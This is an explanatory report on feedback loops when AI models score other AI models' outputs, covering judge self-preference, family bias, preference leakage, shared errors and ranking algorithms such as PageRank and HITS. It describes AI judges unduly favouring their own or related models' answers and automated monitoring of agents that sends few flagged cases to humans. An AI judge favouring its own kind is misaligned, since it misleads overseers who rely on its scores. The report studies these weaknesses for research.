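# Feedback loops when AI models score other AI models' outputs

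## What a closed scoring loop is

A closed scoring loop is a pipeline in which AI-produced scores change what the pipeline produces or scores next, without any outside measurement. Developers often use an AI model to score an answer, summary or piece of code written by a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The scorer may be a different model or a second copy of the same one. Its scores usually affect a later step, such as which answers users see, what the first model learns from, or how much weight the scorer's later scores get. In a closed loop, a small preference in the scoring, justified or not, can reinforce itself until a few outputs, styles or models receive most of the score.

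The pipeline has four parts. A generator produces outputs. A judge, which is a language model prompted or trained for the task, scores, compares or ranks them. In training, a reward model that returns a single number often replaces the judge. A rule then determines what happens with the scores, such as showing the best of five outputs, discarding everything below 7, or training on the winners. The fourth part is the next round, in which whatever the rule changed goes through scoring again. The rule matters as much as the judge, because with the same two models, a pipeline that keeps only the top answer is very different from one that drops only the worst tenth.

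### How a judge scores

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the set of n items to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps a few graded examples), θ is the model's internal parameters, and R is the verdict. If n is one, the judge grades the item. If n is two, it picks the better item, and if n is more than two, it ranks them.

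*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) surveys the uses of each scoring method. Single grades are simple but can miss differences between candidates. Pairwise comparison works best when those differences are subtle. Ranking a whole list suits tasks such as document search, where there are more candidates than places to fill.

The three do not always agree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may grade answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, yet fail to pick A when it compares the two directly. Its comparisons are also not always transitive: it can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Suppose it prefers C to A. In a knockout that starts with A against B, A wins the first match and then loses to C, so C wins. If the first match is B against C, A wins the knockout, and if it is A against C, B wins. The order of the matches would then determine which answer is kept by a rule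 that keeps the winner.

Judges also differ in whether they receive a reference to compare against, such as a known correct answer or a good human translation. A reference-free judge sees only the output and, at most, the source material. It can therefore score open-ended tasks like dialogue, but Li and colleagues point out that it is weak in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. This difference matters a lot for loops because a reference written by a person can serve as an anchor, meaning a measurement the loop cannot influence, while a reference-free judge relies only on its own parameters and its prompt.

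A reward model differs from a prompted judge mainly in where its scoring standard is stored. A prompted judge's parameters stay fixed while it scores, and much of its standard is in the prompt, which a developer can read and edit. To build a reward model, a developer collects pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked the better one, then adjusts the reward model's parameters until the better output tends to get the higher score. The usual method uses the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, in which the probability that output A beats output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of beating B. If A scores 1 higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. The resulting standard is spread across the parameters, so developers can't read it directly and need new preference data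 and more training to change it. If a prompted judge supplied the preference data, the reward model can also learn that judge's biases.

### What the scores can change

The mildest use of a score is to choose among outputs. An email assistant drafts five replies, a judge grades them, and the user sees the top one. This becomes a loop only if the assistant then revises its reply and the judge grades it again. Besides a verdict, a judge can return suggestions for improving the output, which Li and colleagues call feedback. The generator can use these to write a second draft, so the judge's first assessment shapes what the same judge grades next. The generator's parameters don't change, so a user who switches the judge off gets the old assistant back.

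Training on the scores changes the generator itself. Suppose a company wants its customer-service chatbot to sound friendlier. The chatbot writes two answers to each of ten thousand customer questions, a judge model picks the friendlier answer in each pair, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers of that kind. The changed chatbot then writes the next ten thousand pairs, and discarding the scores does not undo the change.

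Scores can also decide how much weight each judge gets, which can create a loop even when the outputs being scored don't change. For example, a school might have three models mark essays and give more weight next term to the models whose marks are closest to the panel's average. Two of the models are similar and keep giving 8, while the third keeps giving 5. With equal weights the average is 7, so the two lenient models are off by 1 and the strict one by 2. If the school sets weights in inverse proportion to those distances, the strict model's weight falls from a third to a fifth. That raises the average to 7.4, which is even further from the strict model's mark. Over the next two terms its weight falls to a ninth and then to about 6%, although nobody has checked whether the essays deserved an 8 or a 5.

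These uses can combine, and the output that is kept or revised can be the judge's own prompt instead of an answer to a user. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a judge rates software code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrites the judge's prompt, and the pipeline keeps the version that scores best against a set of reference ratings.

### When a bias becomes a loop

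A closed scoring loop exists only when a judge model's score changes what the judge scores next or how it scores. Without that effect, a biased score is a one-time error.

Take a judge that gives answers in bullet points an edge they do not deserve. A magazine uses it to compare two chatbots and prints the result. The result is wrong, and if the magazine repeats the test next year on the same chatbots it will be wrong again by about the same amount. Now a developer uses the same judge to pick training material. Half of the generator's answers use bullet points at the start. The judge passes 60% of those and 40% of the rest, and after training the generator produces the two styles in the proportion in which they passed. Bulleted answers make up 60% of the second round. They make up 69% of the third, 77% of the fourth, and after ten rounds of selection about 98%. The judge's edge for bullet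 points was the same in the tenth round as in the first. (Real training is less tidy than this, but the direction is the same.)

To tell the two cases apart, we can imagine replacing this round's scores with random numbers. The loop is closed if this would change the next round's outputs, its generator, or the weights given to its judges. For the magazine, it would change none of these.

The test is useful for cases that look circular at first. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Claude's developer, Anthropic, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on internal records such as Slack messages and rates the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit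 research group that has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did not reach AL5 for any of it.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so models of the same family did much of the work and then rated who had led it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks the company acknowledges. The worry is reasonable because judges can show self-preference, a tendency to score their own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and can favour related models in the same way. A rater with this bias might rate close calls as AL4 instead of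 AL3, the level where a person directs the work closely. The 26% could then be too high. Part of the rise since February could also be an artefact, because more work is now near the border between the two levels.

None of this makes the index a loop by itself, because the ratings are only used to produce a published figure. If that figure is too high in August, it does not change the work records that the raters will read in September. The index would become part of a loop if Anthropic used the ratings to decide which projects to give Claude and then had the same models rate those projects, or if it trained next year's raters on this year's ratings.

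The index does lack an anchor, and Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor metrics of this kind. Such access may not tell the public much. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot weigh these for themselves.

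A loop can also be partly closed. In the pipeline that Wahi describes, senior engineers provided the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 code directories. For the other 39, the ratings came from a model that Wahi had tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. A rewritten judge can therefore gain on most of the test by agreeing more closely with another model, including where that model is wrong. This makes the loop considerably more closed than the phrase "tested against expert ratings" suggests. It is not completely closed, because the 15 human-scored directories still reward agreement with the engineers and the tuned model indirectly reflects some human judgment.

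### Why developers close the loop

Wahi says those 39 ratings were made by models because the alternative was to have no benchmark at all. Most of the pressure towards closed pipelines is similarly practical. Human ratings take time and money, which Li and colleagues give as a main reason for the move to AI judges. An AI judge can also grade the same output again at any hour, for a fraction of the price.

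Speed is a reason to use AI reviewers, separate from price. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produces more code, human review of that code has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the pace. An AI reviewer removes that constraint, but it also creates a closed scoring loop if its verdicts shape what the code-writing model learns or attempts next and no test or person checks them.

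Some AI systems produce more output than people could review at any realistic price. Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer). A second system, which looks at the agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

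Other tasks are hard for people to grade even when they have plenty of time. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people may disagree on whether work that lasts weeks or months was done well, and that employers already struggle to judge human workers on such tasks. An AI judge is tempting here because it always returns a score, but the score does not settle the disagreement, and in a loop the pipeline will act on it anyway. Of the reasons for using AI judges, this seems the hardest to argue with, since spending more on human graders would not remove the difficulty.

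A closed loop does not always go wrong. Developers often want most of the score to go to a few items, styles or models, which the rest of this report calls concentration. If the judge that passed 60% of one kind of answer and 40% of the other had favoured correct answers instead of bulleted ones, the same arithmetic would make about 98% of the answers correct after ten rounds, even though the judge was only somewhat better than a coin toss. Likewise, a model that gets most of the approval from a panel of judges may simply be the best model on the list.

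A steep rise in the judge's scores is not evidence of a fault, because the scores can rise this way whether the answers are improving or the model is only learning what the judge rewards. Telling these cases apart requires a check that the loop has not influenced, such as a person reading a sample of the answers or a program comparing them with known results.

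## Why judges and the models they judge share preferences and errors

A judge's undeserved preferences, such as the one in the bullet-point example, have several origins. A judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. A judge trained on another model's verdicts may have learned that model's preferences. Separately built models also make many of the same mistakes, so a judge can approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

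### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Researchers noticed self-preference first. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) credits Arjun Panickssery and colleagues with showing in 2024 that leading models recognise and favour their own text, and that the bias grows with recognition. But a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. If it votes for itself in 80 of 100 comparisons with a weaker model, we can't tell whether it is biased without knowing how many it should have won.

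Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated how much models favor their own answers when judging. They gave pairs of models 500 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, and each model judged both answers in both orders. Three uninvolved models then voted on the same pairs, and their combined verdict served as the "gold" label. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a score difference into a probability of winning, an undeserved bonus b for the judge's own answer changes the true difference δ to δ + b. Self-preference is the average increase this causes in the judge's chance of picking its own answer, estimated as the gap between its verdicts and the gold ones.

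Correcting for the gold judges' verdicts can reverse a finding of self-preference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was more than the 50.0% Llama gave them but less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave them. In a separate check on 100 pairs, the gold labels matched human verdicts 74% of the time. That is decent agreement for a matter of taste, but all three gold judges could still share a bias.

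Other researchers avoid gold judges by using tasks with known answers, such as coding problems with tests and maths problems with an answer key. The results show which output deserved to win, but only on tasks that least need an AI judge.

Neither method accounts for judges that guess. Chen and colleagues found by far the most self-preference in the smallest models. It was 41.7 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. But a judge that chose at random would vote for itself half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons, it would appear to have 42 points of self-preference even though it didn't favor its own answers.

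Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much authorship matters by changing who wrote the losing answer. Suppose a judge votes for its own answer on 50% of the questions where that answer is worse. They replace it with an answer from a third model that also lost to the same opponent, and ask the judge again. If the judge votes for the third model's answer 45% of the time, only 5 of the original 50 percentage points are due to authorship.

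They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The small models had looked the most biased, but most of them weren't biased, while some of the large ones were. The smallest Qwen model's self-preference on AlpacaEval fell from 49.8% to −0.2%, so it had been guessing. The 32-billion-parameter version kept 11.9 of its 22.3 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B kept 23.3 of 65.4 points, though on only 58 questions. GPT-4, however, voted for its own poor news summaries less often than for other models' poor summaries.

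This does not show that nine-tenths of the problem has gone away. Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference as the extra favor a judge shows its own answers over other models' answers, so their subtraction also removes any preference for other models' bad answers that resemble its own. That preference can drive a feedback loop just as well. Random guessing, by contrast, weakens selection without pushing it in any direction.

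### From the model itself to its relatives

Judges favour answers from related models as well as their own, so self-recognition is not the only cause of the bias, and switching to another judge may not remove it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. None of the comparisons included the judge's own answers.

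Their main contribution is a better comparison. Let P(j, c) be the average share of the vote that judge family j gives to candidate family c. They write it as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is how strong the candidate is in general and γ_jc is the particular favour that j shows it. The obvious test compares Qwen's vote for Qwen with Qwen's votes for the others, which leaves b_c in the answer. By that test Qwen looks badly biased (16 points) and Yi looks fair (−0.4). Comparing Qwen's vote for Qwen with the other judges' votes for Qwen cancels b_c, and now both families come out at 7.6 points. The average over the four is 6.7, from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

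Differences in the judges' skill might still explain part of this. The better a judge is at telling good answers from bad, the wider the gap it reports between strong and weak candidates. Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest, so an accurate Qwen judge and an inaccurate Yi judge could produce their two results without any favouritism. Skill explains Gemma's result less easily, because its own judge gave it 54.3% of the vote while the other judges gave it 45.9%. Adding human verdicts as a control also barely changed the overall family effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

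One likely cause is that judges favor text that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment in a text, and text with high probabilities has low perplexity. A model's own answers are predictable to it almost by definition, and answers from related models are nearly as predictable. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave the average fragment of same-family text a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though this is a statistical association and the researchers do not call it a cause.

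Models can also become related through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between these "students". The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

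With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would rate the other's student about as highly as its own.

The closeness of the relationship mattered a lot:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
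|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for a feedback loop, because the judge's preferences barely weakened over two rounds of training. They passed first into a Mistral model, then through that model's answers into a new one. The training method also matters. Copying the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, while training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave only 5.2%.

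The judges could not have been knowingly rewarding their students, because they identified their own student's text only about as well as chance. A small classifier trained by Li, Sun and colleagues sorted the three students' answers with 82% accuracy, so the answers do contain traces of their source, and a judge can respond to these without being able to identify which model wrote the text. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Self-preference also fell when Chen and colleagues had both models' answers rewritten in one uniform style, from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

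### Judges that learn a teacher's taste

Developers who find GPT-4 too expensive as a judge often train a small open-weight model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-7B in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, rose from 57% to 70%.

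The researchers then tested Mistral on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, for instance by straying off topic or including errors. The untrained Mistral picked the better answer in 32% of these pairs, and the trained one in only 18%. Both scored below chance, so the pairs must be misleading, but the drop after training is evidence of a learned preference. With the older GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the trained Mistral picked the better answer in 27% of pairs.

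The judges' preferences came partly from the explanations they were trained on. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still scored 18%, and the one trained on GPT-3.5's scored 23%. In the cases they read closely, GPT-4 gave weight in its explanations to depth, citations and informativeness, which are typical of its own answers. The small judge trained on those explanations then rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that had missed the question.

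A company that replaces GPT-4 with a judge trained on GPT-4's outputs doesn't get a judgment independent of GPT-4. If GPT-4 also wrote the generator's training data, the judge and the generator were both trained on its outputs.

### Mistakes in common

Judges and generators can also be wrong about the same facts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither company nor architecture.

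This affects scoring because a judge without a reference answer has little to check an answer against except the one it would have given. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost marks where they were right and the key was wrong.

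Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect in real verdicts. Two accurate models will agree often just by both being right, so their similarity measure counts only the excess:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.)

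Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41%. These results don't establish that similarity causes higher marks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

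A study of 130 models found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Current models seem to fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 400 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, against 0.20 for five small open-weight judges on the same pairs. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

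Wrong labels could account for some of that. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. If three judges each have a measured error rate of 8%, 3% of the labels are wrong, and the judges are otherwise independent, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues showed that adding random label errors barely changes the result for their weaker judges, but judges that are right 92% of the time make far fewer errors of their own, so wrong labels would account for a larger share of their measured errors.

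Forecasting partly avoids this problem because events supply the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Surprising events push everyone's errors in the same direction, and the human range comes from other questions, so the true gap may be smaller, though these effects would have to be large to explain all of it.

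It is less clear whether models from the same family share more mistakes than unrelated models. Kim and colleagues found that they do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference among 15 small models on estimation questions, even though the models' errors were strongly correlated overall. Hossain and colleagues found that the result varied by dataset for small judges, and that leading judges shared about as many errors across companies as within one. Even a different kind of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of two "decision models" offered as an alternative. Using a judge from another company is therefore a reasonable precaution against family preference, but a poor one against shared mistakes. A panel of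 judges does not remove shared mistakes either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more than their pairwise correlations would predict.

### Correcting the bias inside one judge

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove a judge's self-preference without retraining it, by changing its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They calculated the difference between the average activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts, and used it as a direction in which to push the judge. They also tried finding such a direction by optimization. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three uninvolved models supplied the gold labels.

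Three of the four resulting corrections reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of its deserved ones and between 20% and 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. A judge that always voted against itself would reverse all of the undeserved votes, so the 97% means little on its own. Retraining the judge on preference pairs reversed only 49% of the undeserved votes, but just 11% of the deserved ones and 8% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5, which looks like the better tradeoff. Adding a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt corrected none of the undeserved votes.

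Liu and colleagues changed the training data instead. They had a cheaper assistant model judge the same pairs of answers as GPT-4. A filter trained on the examples where the two models agreed then removed pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. For the remaining pairs, the assistant listed the serious flaws in both answers and rewrote GPT-4's reasons based on those flaws, and the small judge was trained on the results. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the small judge's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 18% to 39%, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose slightly.

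That is a real gain, but 39% is still worse than a coin toss. The result also depends on how strict the filter is, with a looser setting giving 28% and a stricter one 24%. Much of the benefit comes from using less of GPT-4. With the small Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, the full method reached 37%, while a judge trained only on Qwen's verdicts reached 36%. But the full method beat that judge on most of the ordinary accuracy tests.

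Adjusting the scores afterwards may work better than changing how the judge evaluates. Li, Sun and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's students and found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured a student more often than it wrongly marked one down, by 17.8 points. A correction they estimated from a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced it only to 15.6. When Roytburg and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning against their stricter baseline, self-preference in the Qwen models tended to increase.

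## How iterative ranking algorithms concentrate scores

No correction so far removes all of a judge's bias, and what remains can grow in rankings where models vote on each other and votes from higher-scoring models count for more. If two models favour each other, each one's vote raises the other's score, which gives the other's next vote more weight.

Search engines have ranked web pages this way since the late 1990s, with links as the votes. The best-known method is PageRank, which Google's founders developed. Research on PageRank gives exact figures for how much score a small group can gather by endorsing itself.

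### A circular definition that has a solution

PageRank starts from what Medo (2012), in *Network-based information filtering algorithms*, calls a circular idea: a page is important if important pages link to it. To apply this to models that judge one another, we can put their votes in a trust matrix, T. The entry T_ij is the share of judge i's approval that goes to model j, so each row adds up to 1. If t_j is model j's score and all the scores add up to 1, the circular rule is

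t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_n T_nj, or t = tT for short.

Each judge divides its own score among the models in proportion to its approval of them, and each model's new score is the total it receives. This rule seems circular because it uses the scores to calculate the scores, but we can solve it by starting with equal scores and multiplying by T repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The final scores then satisfy the rule.

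The vector t is an eigenvector of T, which means that the matrix only rescales it. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is 1 here. Medo explains that at least one solution always exists because each row of T adds up to 1. There is only one solution if a chain of one or more votes leads from every model to every other.

The repeated multiplication settles from every starting point only if the votes also don't pass scores back and forth in a regular cycle. If two models give all their trust to each other and start with different scores, they swap scores every round, and the scores never settle.

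Suppose five models, A to E, vote on one another, and none may vote for itself. A and B each give 0.9 of their trust to the other and split the remaining 0.1 among C, D and E. C, D and E each spread their trust evenly over the other four models.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
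| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An equal share for two of the five models would be 40%. If all judges count equally, A and B together get 66%, the sum of their column averages. If the judges are instead weighted by their own scores, the pair's next share is 90% of its current share x plus half of the remainder, which is 0.9x + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 + 0.4x. Starting from 40%, the pair's share rises to 66%, 76%, 81% and 82%, and settles at 83%, leaving C, D and E with about 6% each.

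The votes are the same in every round. The pair gains because the judges that favour it hold a growing share of the voting weight. A and B's own share rises from 40% in the first round to 83% by the end.

The outcome is also very sensitive to how much A and B favour each other. If each gives the other a share m of its trust, together they end with 0.5 / (1.5 − m) of the score, which is 50% at m = 0.5 and 63% at m = 0.7. When m goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the plain average rises by only 2 points, from 66% to 68%, while the iterated score rises by almost 8, from 83% to 91%. A small error in measuring m can therefore cause a large error in the ranking.

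### Rank sinks and damping

If A and B give each other all of their trust, they end up with the whole score. C, D and E still give half of their trust to the pair and get none back, so their combined share halves each round, from 60% to 30% to 15%, and is below 0.1% after ten rounds. A plain average of the same votes would leave them 30%.

A group like this, with votes coming in and none going out, is a rank sink. It ends up with all of the score even if its members are mediocre, because the calculation never compares them with anything outside the group. With two rank sinks, t = tT has more than one solution. If C and D also voted only for each other, any split of the score between the two pairs would satisfy the equation, and the starting weights would decide the result.

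PageRank deals with this through damping, which in general means any change that limits how far one round's scores can reinforce themselves in the next. It mixes the votes with a fixed fallback:

t = d · tT + (1 − d) · u,

where u gives each of the n models the same share, 1/n, and d is the damping factor. For web pages, we can picture someone who clicks on a random link with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there. Medo calculates that the average number of links followed between jumps is d / (1 − d). At the usual value of 0.85 this is between five and six, and at 0.5 it is one. (The name is slightly confusing, because a lower damping factor means more damping.)

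The fallback gives every model a minimum score whatever the votes are, so the pair can no longer take everything:

| How the votes count | Share of A and B at mutual trust 0.9 | Share at mutual trust 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All judges equally | 66% | 70% |
| Iterated, no damping | 83% | 100% |
| Iterated, d = 0.85 | 73% | 84% |
| Iterated, d = 0.5 | 56% | 60% |

At mutual trust 0.9, the standard damping factor (d = 0.85) still gives the pair a higher score than a plain average would. The damping factor has to fall to about 0.71 before the two methods agree.

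Damping also pulls A and B's lead towards 40% whether or not they deserve it. In this example, they stay in first place at any damping factor above zero. A fallback that favours particular models can have a larger effect. For example, a variant called EigenTrust sends the jumps to a set of pre-trusted members.

### The choice of damping factor changes the order

In larger networks, the damping factor d affects the order of the ranking. In *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012) calculated PageRank for 281,903 pages of Stanford University's website at 20 values of d. Raising d from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the order of about 4% of all pairs of pages, or roughly 1.6 billion pairs. Some of the top 50 pages fell to as much as three times their original rank number, and the three pages that competed for first place changed order near d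 = 0.55 and again near d = 0.75.

Part of the explanation is rank sinks, which take more of the score as d approaches 1. But Son and colleagues found that reversals also happen without a true sink. A rank-pocket, their term for a group with many links inside and few leading out, is enough. They built a network of ten pages in which every page can reach every other. The page that came first on other standard measures of importance also came first in PageRank, but only while d was below about 0.7. Above that, pages in a pocket overtook it. A and B form such a pocket at mutual trust 0.9 and become a sink only at 1.0.

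The order of the Stanford pages was most stable around d = 0.65, though Son and colleagues say they don't know how far this applies to other networks. There may be no single right value. Medo describes work on citations between scientific papers that used 0.5, on the grounds that readers typically follow references only about two steps. Lower values bring PageRank closer to a count of incoming links, so choosing d largely means deciding how much the endorser's standing should matter. Anyone who ranks models this way should at least check whether the same model wins at several values of d.

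### Separate scores for judging and for being judged

PageRank gives each page one score, which serves both as its rank and as the weight of its votes. Applying this to language models requires the strong assumption that models that write good answers are also good judges of other models' answers, which may not be true. Jon Kleinberg's HITS algorithm, which appeared at almost the same time, gives each page an authority score for its content and a separate hub score for the quality of its links. In each round, a page's authority score becomes the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score becomes the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The algorithm then rescales both sets of scores so that they don't grow without limit.

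In a panel of judges, the judges would be the hubs and the answers the authorities. An answer does well if trusted judges pick it, and a judge gains trust by picking answers that do well. This rewards judges for agreeing with one another, just as the school in the earlier example rewarded its essay markers.

The result can be much more lopsided than PageRank's. For example, suppose three hubs all link to the same three pages, and eight other hubs link only to a fourth page, X. After the first count, X scores 8 and the other three pages score 3 each. But the first three hubs then score 9 each, because each adds up the scores of three pages, while each of X's hubs scores 8.

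From then on, each full round multiplies the scores in the group of three by 9 and X's score by 8, which are the eigenvalues of the two groups. X stays ahead of each of the three pages for nine rounds, falls behind in the tenth, and has about 0.3% of the total after fifty. Its share approaches zero, although it has more endorsements than any other page, from more hubs.

The ranking in the example also depends on when the calculation stops. X would be first after five rounds and last after ten. *The Rank Convergence of HITS Can Be Slow* (Peserico and Pretto, 2008) proves that on some networks the number of rounds needed to get even part of the top of the list right grows exponentially with the number of pages. This is a worst case, but it means a ranking that looks settled may still be far from its final order.

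Lempel and Moran (2000), in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*, named this problem the tightly knit community effect. A small, densely linked group of pages can outrank a larger and more relevant group with looser links. They found examples when they ran HITS on real search results in February 1999. For the query "movies", the top 30 authorities were all pages of Microsoft's MSN portal, including its white pages and sports scores. The hubs linking to them were MSN's own city film guides, almost all of which linked to the same set of pages. The top ten authorities for "Java" all belonged to one company, EarthWeb, and the top ten for "abortion" were all pro-life sites.

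Lempel and Moran had already removed links between pages of the same domain, so that no site could raise its score by linking to itself. This didn't help, because Microsoft and EarthWeb had spread their pages over several domains. Forbidding a model to judge its own answers has the same weakness, since judges also favour answers from related models. A and B reached 83% even though neither voted for itself.

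### What SALSA changes

HITS gives a hub more influence the more pages it links to, because the hub adds its full score to each of them. In SALSA, Lempel and Moran's alternative, each hub divides its score among the pages it links to, and each page then divides its score among the hubs that link to it. This keeps the total score constant, so a dense group's score grows no faster than a sparse group's.

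Within any group of pages connected by links, a page's share of the group's score is then its number of incoming links divided by the total number of links in the group. If a collection has several unconnected groups, each group keeps a share of the total score equal to its share of the pages. In the example, the group of three therefore has three-quarters of the score and X has one-quarter, so all four pages tie at 25%. That is much better for X than zero, though X still gets no credit for having eight links where the others have three.

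X gets that credit as soon as a link connects the two groups. If one of X's hubs also links to one of the three pages, there are 18 links in total, and SALSA gives X 8/18, or 44%. The newly linked page gets 22% and the other two 17% each. HITS ranks X last on the same links, with 19%.

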